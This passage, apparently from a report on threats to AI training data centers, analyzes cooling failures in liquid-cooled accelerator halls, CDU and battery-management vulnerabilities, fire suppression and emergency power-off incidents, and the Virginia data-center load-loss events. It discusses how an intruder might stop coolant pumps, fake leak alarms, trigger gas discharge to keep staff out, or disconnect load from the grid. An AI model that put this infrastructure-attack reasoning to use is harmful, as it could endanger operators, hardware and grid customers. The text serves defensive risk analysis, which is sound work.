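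Coinbase ran its trading system on five closely connected servers in one zone because spreading them out would have slowed trading. The system could run only with a majority of those servers, and it lost three about two hours after the chillers failed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Reliability fail* points out that Coinbase had no automatic way to move the system to another zone.

Large training runs have a similar constraint because their accelerators need very fast links and usually sit close together, so AWS's standard advice to spread an application over several zones is of limited use to them. But a training run can tolerate an interruption better than an exchange, because it can resume from its last checkpoint if the accelerators survive.

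It is less certain that accelerators would survive as well as the servers in these accidents did. Microsoft decided to shut down the halls almost three hours after its chillers failed. Densely packed, liquid-cooled accelerators may have only minutes before they overheat, so their protection has to work automatically, without waiting for staff to reach the roof.

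## What happens when cooling stops in a liquid-cooled accelerator hall

Most servers survived the accidents in Tokyo and Australia because they switched themselves off or staff switched them off in time. With liquid-cooled accelerators, there is much less time to do this. The time available depends on whether the cooling system has stopped removing heat from the liquid or stopped circulating it.

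In a loss of heat rejection, the pumps still push coolant past the chips, but the coolant can't get rid of its heat, for example because the chillers are off. All the liquid in the loop then warms up together. In a loss of flow, the pumps have stopped, so the small amount of liquid inside each cold plate heats up quickly while the rest of the loop absorbs almost no heat.

### Estimating the time available

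The same formula gives a rough thermal ride-through for both failures:

t = m × c × ΔT / P

Here t is the time in seconds and m is the mass that absorbs the heat, in kilograms. The specific heat, c, is the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree, about 4,180 joules for water. ΔT is the temperature rise the equipment can tolerate, and P is the heat it gives off, in watts. The formula assumes that the power stays constant, the heat spreads evenly through the mass and none of it escapes.

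Lenovo lists 118 kilowatts of liquid-cooled equipment in a rack of NVIDIA GB300 accelerators, and another 18 kilowatts cooled by air. If heat rejection fails with an illustrative 100 kilograms of water circulating through the rack, the water warms by 10 °C in 100 × 4,180 × 10 ÷ 118,000, or about 35 seconds. CoolIT (2025), a cold plate maker, gives the industry's recommended flow for very powerful chips as 1.5 liters per minute per kilowatt. At that rate, the water passes through the rack about once every 34 seconds and comes back nearly 10 °C warmer each time.

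If the chillers stop but every pump keeps running, the water in the building's loop also absorbs heat. That could extend the time before the hardware overheats to minutes, depending on how much water the loop holds.

When coolant stops flowing, much less mass is available to absorb the heat. According to *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* (2026), each GPU in NVIDIA's GB200 can give off 1,200 watts. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the cold plate and nearby coolant absorb 500 joules per degree of warming, and that the chip can warm by 30 degrees before it reaches a limit. It would reach that limit in 500 × 30 ÷ 1,200, or about 12 seconds. The time would be slightly longer if the pumps took a few seconds to coast to a stop.

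### What measurements show

The best measurements come from ordinary processors, not accelerators. *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* (Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia, 2017) describes an experiment at Binghamton University that switched off both pumps feeding a rack of 14 servers. At full load, with coolant at 45 °C, the most powerful processors began to slow themselves down after 23 seconds. With coolant at 20 °C, they began to slow down after 34 seconds, only 11 seconds later. Cutting the load to a quarter more than doubled the time at both temperatures.

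These processors were rated at only 160 watts. Once they slowed down, their temperature leveled off, partly because the server fans were still removing some of the heat. The researchers restarted the pumps before anything overheated, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the processors' thermal protection had failed.

The results also suggest that 500 joules per degree may be too high. One of these processors ran at 61 °C while the liquid removed about 105 watts from it, and it slowed down at 87 °C. If it warmed by 26 degrees in 23 seconds, the chip and its surroundings absorbed only about 100 joules per degree. An accelerator has a larger cold plate, but if it also absorbed only 100 joules per degree, it would warm by 30 degrees in 2.5 seconds at 1,200 watts. An accelerator at full power would therefore likely take between a few seconds and a little over ten to warm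 that much.

Industry estimates of the time before overheating mostly agree. *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023), a report from the Uptime Institute's research unit, estimates "seconds" for ordinary cold plates, 30 to 60 seconds for cold plates whose coolant boils, and minutes for servers submerged in a tank of liquid. Boiling coolant allows more time because it absorbs extra heat. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) also gives an estimate of seconds.

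Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* claims that a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second. A 1,200-watt chip with a 30-degree margin would heat up that fast only if the heat had spread into no more metal than the equivalent of about 100 grams of copper. A chip could also reach its limit that quickly if it was already running close to it or had poor contact with its cold plate. But Vertiv describes no measurement, and the article promotes the company's backup power for cooling equipment.

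In a call for research proposals due in December 2025, ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, stated that there were no published data on how fast the liquid may safely warm after various failures. The call, *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, asks researchers to repeat the Binghamton test with much more powerful chips.

### Why air-cooled halls have more time

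ASHRAE writes that servers in an air-cooled hall could typically run without cooling for at least a minute, and often several, before they had to slow down. One reason is that the heat is less concentrated than in a liquid-cooled hall. Another is that each server has its own fans, which run on UPS power and keep moving air over the chips after the building's air handlers stop. A liquid-cooled server usually has no pump of its own, so its coolant flow depends entirely on external equipment.

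Fans can keep some liquid-cooled computers running when liquid cooling stops. In February 2020, staff at Sandia National Laboratories switched off all the CDUs of the Attaway supercomputer and ran it at full load for eight minutes. Smith, Martinez and Irwin (2020), in *Cooling Performance Testing of Attaway's Negative Pressure CDU*, report that the fans sped up to about 23,000 revolutions per minute and handled the entire cooling load. Some processors slowed down, but the computer kept working. One of the three works for Chilldyne, which made the CDUs.

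This worked because Attaway's cold plates had metal fins that could also give up heat to the air. Relying on air would be much harder in the GB300 rack, where the air cooling normally removes 18 kilowatts and would have to remove another 118.

### From spare pumps to power-off

Several protections stand between a cooling failure and a ruined accelerator, in roughly this order:

| Protection | If heat rejection stops | If flow stops | What it depends on |
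| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spare pumps and CDUs | No help if the chillers are off | Helps unless all of them stop | CDU controllers, often networked |
| UPS for the pumps | Keeps the liquid moving | Helps if the cause is a power cut | UPS, often networked |
| Buffer tank | Adds time | No help | Running pumps |
| Chip slows down | Reduces the heat | Reduces the heat | Software, then hardware in the server |
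| Chip shuts down | Removes most of the heat | Removes most of the heat | Hardware in the server |
| Rack power-off | Removes all the heat | Removes all the heat | Management software, sometimes the BMS |

Spare pumps handle ordinary breakdowns well. When Alkharabsheh and colleagues stopped one of their two pumps, the flow fell by a third and the processors were unaffected. But Data Center Post warns that in some early liquid-cooling systems, a single valve, pump or PLC can shut down a whole loop. An intruder who can command every pump can also shut down a loop that has no such single point of failure.

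A UPS for the pumps matters more with liquid cooling than with air. Cooling equipment usually lacks this backup, and Davis and Bizo write that generators can take up to a minute to restart it after a power cut. Cold-plate accelerators running at full power would probably slow down or shut down before then, because they can go only seconds without coolant flow. Vertiv says that a voltage dip of 10 to 15 percent can also stop the drives that run pumps and fans. A UPS prevents this, but it doesn't help if someone orders the pumps to stop.

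A buffer tank adds water to the cooling loop. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) describes designs that use a small storage tank or larger pipes to absorb heat while the central plant responds. The loop would need about 500 kilograms of water to limit the GB300 rack's temperature rise to 10 degrees over three minutes. The tank has no controller for an intruder to misuse, but it only helps while the pumps are running.

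The next protections are in the server. Software slows the GPU first, hardware slows it further if it keeps warming, and at a higher limit the GPU shuts down to avoid damage, according to a user's summary of NVIDIA's documentation in *Nvidia-smi GPU T.Limit/ GPU Shutdown T.Limit Temp*, a thread on the company's developer forum. A reply in another thread, *Nvidia-smi GPU target temperature / Maximum Operating Temperature*, gives example limits for a fan-cooled GPU of 92 °C for slowing down and 95 °C for shutdown. Liquid-cooled models may have different limits.

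At 1,200 watts and 500 joules per degree, a chip warms by 2.4 degrees per second. If slowing the chip down had no effect, it would cross such a three-degree gap in just over a second, too fast for any operator to react. Moving the work to other servers, as Alkharabsheh and colleagues suggest, can preserve a service but is too slow to save the chip. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about computers in space, though its example module would take about a minute to use up its margin.

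An intruder in the BMS or a CDU can't change these limits, because the GPU measures its own temperature. They would also have to break into the servers, and it is unclear from the forum threads how much of the protection they could alter by controlling the server's firmware.

Vertiv writes that the shutdown saves the chip, but that memory, power regulators and storage may lack equivalent protection. This is plausible, since Microsoft lost storage components in the Australian accident, though in an ordinary cloud data center. Vertiv's article also claims that 30 seconds without cooling is enough to permanently damage the chip, which would require the shutdown to fail. Davis and Bizo also list chip damage as a possible result of lost flow, but don't estimate how often it happens.

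The final step, cutting power to the rack, depends much more on networked equipment. NVIDIA's *Base Command Manager Integration with Building Management System* describes leak sensors inside each server tray, in the rack, and in the CDUs and pipes. The tray's management controller handles the tray sensors, and the customer's BMS handles the rack sensors. NVIDIA sells software that combines leak detection with power control and responses to leaks across the data center. Linking detection to power control can protect a rack from a real leak. But if the software relies only on the BMS to decide when to cut power, an intruder could turn off healthy racks by faking a leak alarm, or let water spread by suppressing a real one.

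### Damage that a shutdown doesn't prevent

Switching off an accelerator stops it from overheating, but water can still ruin it. Davis and Bizo estimate that a leak inside a server affects it in "effectively zero" time, and that the hardware typically has to be replaced completely because of short circuits. The water may also spill into other servers in the rack. They rate the likelihood of a leak as low to moderate, increasing with the number of tube connections and the frequency of maintenance.

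TweakTown, citing the Taiwanese outlet UDN, reported that faulty connectors, hoses or pipes had leaked in NVIDIA GB200 AI racks, and that the problem was found before mass production. One remedy is to keep the cooling loop below atmospheric pressure, as Sandia did with Attaway, so that a damaged hose sucks in air instead of leaking water. Smith and colleagues reported nine months without a leak.

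A remote attacker might be able to raise the pressure in a cooling loop. Pumps and valves cause pressure shocks when they change the flow abruptly, and these shocks can act within seconds. StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 Flags Four Ways Direct-to-Chip Cooling Loops Go Wrong*, an account of ASHRAE's May 2026 bulletin, describes excess pressure in the IT equipment as the expensive failure that designers try to avoid. The bulletin advises designers to model pressure changes throughout the loop and to set relief valves below the equipment maker's maximum. It also cites a safety standard that requires a test at 1.5 times the rated maximum. Ordinary relief valves are mechanical, so they still open if an intruder has taken over the controller. Neither the bulletin's warning nor the test requirement shows that hostile pump commands could burst a properly built loop.

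Coolant can also be too cold. If it is below the dew point, the temperature at which moisture in the air turns to liquid, water can collect on pipes and cold plates. CDUs use a humidity sensor to prevent this. On Attaway, the CDU turns off the pump that feeds its heat exchanger when the coolant gets too cold. An intruder might be able to defeat this protection because it relies on a sensor and a controller. Condensation should take longer than a leak to cause harm, because the surfaces first have to cool and collect moisture. Halls designed for coolant at 45 °C have a wide margin above the dew point, especially if they have no chiller.

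Corrosion is much slower. The coolant contains additives that protect metal and prevent bacterial growth, and some CDUs top them up automatically. According to StorageReview, iron from badly treated steel can clog the fine channels in cold plates, and the damage may appear only months after the system starts up. IBM's *Water cooling system specification and requirements* says that pitting, or localized corrosion, typically takes about two years to make copper tubes leak.

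An attacker who disabled the dosing system would therefore have to stay unnoticed for a long time, and routine laboratory tests of the coolant should reveal the problem, although CDU readings alone might not. Electronic Design's *The Hidden Signals Inside a Liquid-Cooling System* explains that a CDU can compensate for a clogging filter by speeding up its pumps, so the chips stay at the right temperature while the system gets closer to failure. This kind of damage more plausibly results from neglect than from an attempt to delay a rival's training run.

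Repeated heating and cooling can also wear out electronics, because solder, silicon and circuit boards expand by different amounts. Accelerators' own workloads already cause rapid temperature swings. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes power surges that rise in less than a millisecond as thousands of chips start and stop computing together. These surges concentrate heat in connectors and solder joints. The temperature protections respond to averaged readings and miss the fastest surges, so the stress builds up undetected.

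An attacker who repeatedly stopped and restarted the cooling would add slower but larger temperature swings. The review doesn't estimate how many swings a joint can survive, so it can't be used to calculate how long such an attack would take. A handful of shutdowns would probably do little, since manufacturers expect their equipment to be turned off and on. Hundreds might cause damage, but staff would almost certainly investigate long before then.

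### Flaws in CDU controllers

The CDU is the most direct route to a loss of flow because it runs the pumps closest to the chips. The disclosed flaws in UPS cards, DCIM software and building controllers show how an attacker might gain access to such a device, but none of them is in a CDU. That may only be because researchers have studied CDUs less, since CDUs became common much more recently.

Newer models have many of the features that made those other devices attractive to attackers. Trane Technologies (2026) advertises a one-megawatt CDU that communicates over Modbus and BACnet, among other protocols, and offers remote firmware upgrades as an option. Several units can share setpoints and schedules, which makes a hall easier to run, but if an intruder changed a shared setpoint, the change would also apply to the spare CDUs.

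A one-megawatt unit can cool about eight GB300 racks. A large site would have hundreds of these units, so the effect of a break-in would depend on whether they all took commands from the same controller. The brochure describes no security flaw and doesn't show how well Trane protects the upgrade process. A local rule against stopping the last running pump and flow switches wired directly to an alarm would each limit the danger.

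### Tenants who overheat a shared hall

Someone who rents servers can heat a data center without tampering with its controls. *Thermal Management in Large Data Centers* (Saridou, Bendiab and colleagues, 2021) surveys research on these "thermal attacks". A malicious tenant runs very demanding programs on many machines at once, producing more heat than the shared cooling can remove. The hot air then raises the temperature of other customers' servers.

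The attack exploits the fact that some operators install more servers than their power and cooling could support at full load, because customers rarely use all their capacity at once. One study in the survey found that an attack on 2 percent of the servers could dramatically affect temperatures throughout a data center. Malicious programs are also hard to distinguish from legitimate ones that need a lot of computing power. Saridou and colleagues add that a chip's own sensor doesn't reliably indicate the temperature of the air around it.

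The survey overstates the evidence when it says reported incidents have shown that such attacks can destroy thousands of servers. It names no such incident, and it notes that servers or whole racks shut down when the incoming air gets too hot.

The research concerns air-cooled halls with many tenants, and a hall of liquid-cooled accelerators differs in ways that mostly favor the defender. Liquid carries most of the heat away before it can reach a neighbor's rack, although racks on the same CDU still share its capacity. Training runs all the accelerators near full power for weeks, so operators have to design the cooling for that load, and a tenant could add little heat beyond it. Where one company occupies the whole hall, there is no other tenant to attack it.

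The risk is greater at a site that rents accelerators to many tenants and has installed more of them than it can cool at once. It would be greater still if one chiller were already out of service. The operator can still stop the attack by capping the power of the tenant's servers, which doesn't require control of the cooling plant.

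## The Daejeon battery fire, emergency power-off and fire suppression

Accelerators can switch themselves off before they overheat, but that doesn't protect them from a fire in the same room. On September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data center that ran many of the South Korean government's computer systems. All 709 systems there stopped, and the last came back 95 days later. Officials attributed the fire to careless electrical work, not an attack.

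### How the fire started

The batteries were part of the center's UPS. When the center opened in 2005, it kept its batteries in a separate basement room, but after 2012 it put them in the server rooms, and in 2014 it began using lithium-ion ones. A former official gives this history in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회). After a battery fire at another data center, in Pangyo in 2022, the center decided to move the batteries back to the basement to prevent a similar fire. Workers were moving them on September 26 when the fire started.

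Financial News' *BAI* (2026) summarizes the findings of the state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection. The winning contractors illegally passed the job to another company, which gave part of it to two firms that weren't registered for electrical work. Workers dismantled the racks without fully cutting the power to them and didn't properly insulate the cable ends. The auditors presume that sparks between two racks started the fire.

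Police reached similar conclusions. They booked five people on charges of professional negligence and allege that the workers also failed to discharge the batteries properly, according to w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025). Two days after the fire, The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Fire Targets "Aged Battery" as Police Launch Dedicated Investigation Team* reported that investigators were first focusing on an "aged battery". Age may have made the battery more likely to fail, but live, badly insulated cables can spark whatever the battery's age.

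The center also missed a chance to find the danger before the fire. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that the fire agency asked to inspect the center five months before the fire, but an official refused because the server rooms were a security zone.

### Why one room stopped 709 systems

Security cameras recorded a spark near the top of a battery shelf at about 8:16 p.m., followed by a chain of explosions, according to Batteries News' *NIRS data center battery spark triggers chain explosions in Daejeon government compound*. The fire burned for almost 22 hours and gutted one server room on the fifth floor. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that the fire burned 384 battery packs and directly took down 96 government systems.

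Staff shut down the other 613 systems between 2:50 and 6:20 the next morning. The strategy committee's timeline shows that cooling on the lower floors came back early on September 28, and that staff began restarting systems there that evening. Fifth-floor equipment that hadn't burned took longer because workers first had to clean off the dust. A neighboring server room didn't get its power back until October 11.

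Staff restored 693 systems in Daejeon by November 14. They moved the other 16 to a center in Daegu and restored the last of them on December 30. The auditors attribute part of the delay to poor planning. The Daejeon center had set no target recovery times and began with the most heavily damaged rooms rather than the most important systems. Twelve of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore.

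The fire destroyed G-Drive, an online store for civil servants' working files, and about 858 terabytes of data could not be recovered. The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* reports that G-Drive had 125,000 actual users, and quotes an official who believed that final reports survived in a separate document system. G-Drive had no external backup because of its large capacity and slow storage, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. TechRadar reports that the other 95 systems had backups.

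The center estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won (about $44 million). A study for the auditors put it at 351.1 billion won, including social costs.

A fire like this could be much worse for an AI developer than a cooling failure, because it could destroy a training run's checkpoints along with the accelerators. Checkpoint copies stored in another building would save the work, though the developer would still have to replace the hardware.

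### Why lithium-ion fires are hard to stop

In thermal runaway, a battery cell produces heat faster than it can lose it, which speeds up the reactions that produce the heat. *Materials design for thermally improved safety in lithium-ion batteries* divides the process into two stages. In the first, at 80 to 110 °C, a protective layer on one electrode breaks down and the electrode starts reacting with the liquid around it. Cooling the cell can still stop the process at this stage. The cell warms by less than 0.05 °C per minute at first, and at that rate a rise of 20 degrees would take more than six hours.

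At about 130 °C, the plastic film that separates the electrodes melts, and the cell short-circuits internally. Above 200 °C, some electrode materials release oxygen, which reacts with the cell's flammable liquid electrolyte and gives off far more heat. Neighboring cells then heat up and go through the same process. A sudden electrical fault can heat part of a cell so quickly that there is little or no gradual heating beforehand.

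Many data centers use gas to put out fires because it leaves no water on the equipment. Some gases work by reducing the oxygen in the room, which is less effective against a battery that releases its own oxygen. In Daejeon, the gas system activated but didn't stop the fire, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored*. Water works better because it cools the cells, but the data center asked firefighters not to use it, for fear of damaging the computers.

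A separate battery room reduces the danger only if it is properly isolated from other equipment. Cha, in *Lee Jong-ho*, reports on a government briefing about a fire at a data center in Pangyo run by SK C&C. The fire disrupted the services of the internet companies Kakao and Naver. The batteries were in a room on the third basement floor, but power cables ran above them, and there was no complete barrier between them and some of the UPS units. Heat apparently disabled those units. Cutting the power so that firefighters could safely spray water then caused a wider outage.

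South Korea's new rules for public data centers, in force since February 2026, address both weaknesses by requiring fire-resistant walls between batteries and other equipment and banning power cables from battery rooms. The Daejeon center has finished moving its batteries out of the server rooms, but backup arrangements for 97 of its main systems won't all be ready until 2028, according to 이데일리's *‘행정망 마비’ 되풀이 막을까…윤호중, 화재 1년 국정자원 점검* (2026). The government plans to close the center by 2030. *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄* (최, 2026) reports a goal of restoring the most important public systems within an hour of a disaster.

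Lithium-ion batteries also burned at a Digital Realty data center in Singapore on September 10, 2024. The fire disrupted Alibaba Cloud, which had to dry some of its hardware before restarting it. As in Daejeon, equipment that the flames did not reach was out of use for days.

These fires are a reason to be cautious about putting backup batteries inside AI racks, one of the alternatives to a central UPS. A rack battery is much smaller than a room full of UPS batteries, so a fire in one should be easier to contain. But it sits right beside the accelerators, and the smoke and water from one burning rack could ruin many others.

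### What a battery management system can prevent

A battery management system measures cell voltage, current and temperature. It uses these readings to estimate how much charge is left and to even out differences between cells. If a reading passes a safe limit, the system can open a switch that disconnects the battery from its charger and load.

Disconnecting a battery prevents further overcharging, but it can't stop a short circuit inside a cell or a reaction that is already producing its own heat. The system can also miss warning signs. In Pangyo, it showed a normal temperature until just before the fire, and the minister responsible concluded that a single temperature sensor wasn't enough.

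An intruder who controlled this system might hide a dangerous condition or remove a safety limit. The most complete demonstration on real hardware used electric scooters. In *E-Trojans*, Casagrande, Cestaro and colleagues (2024) replaced the firmware in the scooters' battery management systems, which didn't check for a valid signature. Their firmware disabled the voltage limits and could show the owner false readings. In three and a half hours, it drained an older model's battery so deeply that the scooter permanently lost about half its range.

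A newer model lost only about 10 percent in ten hours. Its motor controller measured the voltage independently and reported an error, which kept the battery from reaching the most harmful level. Overcharging was even harder because it also required a faulty or compromised charger. Casagrande and colleagues tested overcharging with a laboratory power supply and stopped for safety after passing the battery's upper limit, so they didn't show that the attack would start a fire.

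Attackers can also mislead the charger directly. In *Assault and Battery* (2023), Szakály, Köhler and colleagues used radio interference to make a commercial charger underestimate a battery's voltage and keep charging. One lithium-ion cell reached about 80 °C after roughly two hours and failed permanently. Another bulged slightly but kept about its normal capacity. In a separate test with equipment a hobbyist could buy, the interference had a significant effect only within about two meters, so an attacker would need to be in or next to the battery room.

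*Exploring Adversarial Threat Models in Cyber Physical Battery Systems* (2024) tested harmful charging patterns on a commercial battery and used false voltage readings to hide them. It assumes the attacker can already change both the current and the readings, which would be the difficult part in a data center.

Other results come only from models. *Dual State-space Fidelity Blade (D-STAB)* (2025) shows how an attacker could hide harmful charging in the difference between a detailed battery model and the simplified kind that battery management systems often rely on. *Vulnerabilities of Electric Vehicle Battery Packs to Cyberattacks* (2017) calculates that an intruder could seriously degrade a car's battery in under two hours by draining it too far. *KAN-Koopman Based Rapid Detection Of Battery Thermal Anomalies With Diagnostics Guarantees* (2026) models overheating caused by corrupted charging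 commands to detect it early.

None of these experiments used a data center UPS battery. To set one on fire remotely, an intruder would probably have to make the UPS overcharge it and stop the battery management system from disconnecting it. The two usually have separate controllers, though an intruder may be able to reach both from the same network. Armis showed that hostile firmware can misuse a UPS's power electronics to overheat a capacitor, but a hardware circuit blocked the company's attempt to short-circuit the battery.

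Fuses protect well against a short circuit, which produces a very large current, but less well against overcharging, which can happen at a normal current. Szakály and colleagues note that the resettable fuses in many cells trip only above the discharge limit, which is often much higher than the charging limit. A hardwired cut-off with its own voltage sensor would stop overcharging. Cell design helps too. Many cells have a vent that releases pressure, and cells made with iron phosphate release oxygen much less readily than those made with the layered oxides common in other lithium-ion batteries.

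Nobody has publicly traced a data center battery fire to an attack, but the causes of some fires remain unknown. Oh reported in the newspaper Asia Economy that the government could trace the Pangyo fire only to a battery. Control Global's *Cyber-vulnerable battery systems are catching fire and communicate directly to China* quotes an EPRI finding that a significant fraction of failures in large power grid batteries also had no known cause.

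An undetected attack is therefore possible, but manufacturing defects and bad workmanship are known to start such fires and are much more likely explanations. Korean investigators blamed faulty batteries for four of five grid-storage fires, according to Joo's *ESS Fire Secondary Investigation Team*. A fire can destroy the controller that recorded the battery readings, so an operator that keeps a copy of them in another building has a better chance of finding the cause.

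### Emergency power-off

An emergency power-off (EPO) button cuts the power to a whole room. It protects firefighters who need to spray water on electrical equipment, and it stops a faulty machine from feeding a fire. In Daejeon, staff took almost three hours to cut the power to the burning room, and the auditors criticized them for not doing it before firefighters arrived. EPO can't make a battery harmless, though, because a charged cell still holds its energy after the button disconnects it.

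In the United States, the National Electrical Code has special wiring rules for computer rooms. An operator that uses them must normally provide a way to disconnect both the computers and the room's cooling, with controls that firefighters can reach. An operator that follows the code's ordinary wiring rules instead avoids this requirement. The code also exempts some critical sites that have trained staff on duty at all times and suitable fire protection. These exceptions exist partly because a single button can cut the power even when the power supply is fully redundant.

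People sometimes press the emergency power-off button by mistake, for example because they think it opens the door. Covers and clear labels make this less likely. Automatic shutdowns can also go wrong. In February 2019, the American bank Wells Fargo lost online banking and other services after smoke from routine maintenance led to a power shutdown at one of its facilities.

At least one person has used an emergency power-off (EPO) button for sabotage. In April 2007, a contractor at the California Independent System Operator, which manages most of the state's power grid, pressed the button and shut down much of the operator's data center. The grid kept working. The contractor needed access to the building but no technical skill.

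A remote attacker would usually find EPO harder to reach than a UPS network card, because the button is normally wired directly to the breakers and the UPS, with no software between them. But the circuit may also be connected to other systems, such as a fire alarm panel that triggers the power-off automatically, and an intruder who controlled the panel might be able to trigger it too. Operators should check what can activate the circuit as well as where the buttons are. An intruder who can already turn off every UPS in a hall doesn't need EPO, because the effect on the computers is nearly the same.

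### When fire suppression causes the outage

On June 10, 2021, a control system failure stopped several air handlers at an AWS data center in Frankfurt. Temperatures rose and servers began shutting down. AWS said its staff would normally have restored the cooling before customers noticed, but the fire suppression system activated and released a gas that removes oxygen from the air. Staff had to evacuate and couldn't return until the fire department confirmed there was no fire and the air was safe to breathe.

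The suppression system was designed to activate only when it detected smoke, and AWS said the system should not have discharged. AWS didn't report an attack, but the accident shows how an attacker could delay the recovery as well as cause the outage. If an attacker stopped the cooling and triggered the gas, staff couldn't enter the building to run the cooling by hand.

A discharge can also cause a cooling failure. In September 2017, workers maintaining the suppression system at a Microsoft data center in Ireland accidentally released the gas. The air handlers shut down automatically, as designed, to avoid spreading a fire or removing the gas. Some servers then overheated and switched off or restarted, and customers had problems for about seven hours.

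On September 10, 2016, the Dutch bank ING was testing the fire suppression system at its main Romanian data center, in Bucharest, when the gas came out at unusually high pressure. The noise reached at least 130 decibels, the most the recording equipment could measure, and its vibrations damaged dozens of hard drives. Customers couldn't use cards, cash machines or online banking for about ten hours.

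Hard drives are vulnerable because they read data with a tiny arm that floats just above a spinning disk, and a loud noise can shake the arm out of position or into the disk. Accelerators have no such parts, and neither do solid-state drives, which usually hold the data that an AI system needs quickly. The Bucharest accident is therefore poor evidence that a gas discharge could destroy accelerators, but it suggests a risk to the hard drives that many data centers still use for bulk storage, which may hold training data or older checkpoints. Using quieter nozzles and placing them farther from the drives reduces this risk.

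An attacker would usually have to take over the fire panel to trigger a discharge remotely. Many data centers allow the BMS to receive alarms from the panel but not to send it commands, and many panels release gas only after two separate detectors respond. Both safeguards depend on how the installer set up the panel. In May 2025, CISA warned of a built-in password in a fire panel made by Consilium Safety that could let an attacker operate the panel remotely. Some fire panels therefore have the same weaknesses as other networked controllers, although the advisory didn't describe an attack or a data center discharge.

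## The July 2024 Virginia load loss and attacks on the grid through data centers

An intruder who controls a data center's power equipment can also disconnect the data center from the grid. Data centers are among the grid's largest customers, so if many disconnected at once, the disturbance could reach homes and businesses that have nothing to do with AI. A similar mass disconnection happened by accident on July 10, 2024, when data centers in Northern Virginia with a combined demand of about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power at nearly the same time.

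### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

The event began when a lightning arrester, which protects a power line from voltage surges, failed and caused a short circuit on a 230-kilovolt line. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) published its findings in January 2025 in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

Breakers cleared the short circuit in 42 milliseconds. Many faults on overhead lines clear on their own, for example when a fallen branch burns away, so utilities set breakers to reconnect the line automatically. This fault was permanent, and each attempt to reconnect caused another short circuit. The breakers at each end of the line tried three times. The first attempts at the two ends were simultaneous and caused a single voltage dip, so there were six dips in 82 seconds, including the one from the original fault.

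The voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal, but the six dips together lasted only about a third of a second. A UPS can carry servers through much longer interruptions, and battery-based units normally return the load to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. But some of the data centers had controls that count voltage dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, these controls move the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected at that point and stayed off the grid for hours.

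Counting voltage dips makes sense for a single building, because repeated dips suggest that the supply is about to fail. But neighboring data centers experience the same dips, and if they use similar settings, they all disconnect from the grid at the same time. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer writing in a personal capacity, blames a lack of coordination between the counting schemes and the utility's normal sequence for reconnecting a line.

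When demand fell, generators briefly produced more power than the grid needed and sped up. The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage also rose, because lightly loaded lines lose less of it. It peaked at 7 percent above normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitor banks, which keep voltage up when demand is high. NERC considered neither change dangerous, but warned that planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large generators, not of this much demand.

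### Estimating the change in frequency

A simple formula relates the power lost to the change in frequency:

Δf = ΔP / β

Here ΔP is the sudden change in demand, in megawatts, and β is the grid's frequency response, or how many megawatts generators and loads adjust by for a given change in frequency. Virginia is part of the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronized grid that covers most of the United States and Canada east of the Rocky Mountains. NERC's *2025 Frequency Bias Settings* (2025) lists a required response of 922.9 megawatts per 0.1 hertz for this grid. At that response, losing 1,500 megawatts of demand would raise the frequency by 1,500 ÷ 922.9 × 0.1, or about 0.16 hertz.

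The actual rise was 0.047 hertz, less than a third as much, because 922.9 megawatts per 0.1 hertz is a required minimum and the real response was much stronger. Working backward from the event gives roughly 3,200. This is approximate, since the load didn't all leave at once and the frequency may not have been exactly 60 hertz beforehand.

The grid's size therefore provides a lot of protection. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, already serves around 10,000 megawatts of large computing sites, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). If all of them disconnected at once, the frequency would rise by about 0.3 hertz if the response was as strong as in 2024, or about 1.1 hertz with the minimum response. The calculation leaves out voltage, which depends much more on where the load is and could cause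 trouble first.

### A larger event in 2026

On July 22, 2026, part of another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia came loose, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. Breakers again cleared the fault correctly, and data centers again switched to backup power. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) includes preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. Sites with a combined demand of 2,970 megawatts disconnected from the grid first. This raised the voltage, and about a minute later, sites with another 1,099 megawatts of demand disconnected because the voltage was too high.

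Demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts overall, more than a fifth of the total in Dominion's area. The grid's frequency rose to 60.092 hertz. PJM brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes, and the data centers returned within half an hour. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* calls the event the largest of its kind in PJM's history and reports that a loss similar to the 2024 one also occurred in February 2025.

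The second wave matters for judging an attack because an intruder who disconnected enough data center load to disturb the local voltage might cause other data centers to disconnect without breaking into them.

### Losing load, regaining it and swinging

A sudden loss of demand leaves the grid with too much power. Generators have to reduce their output quickly, but Savalia points out that those already at their minimum can't. Operators also have to lower the voltage.

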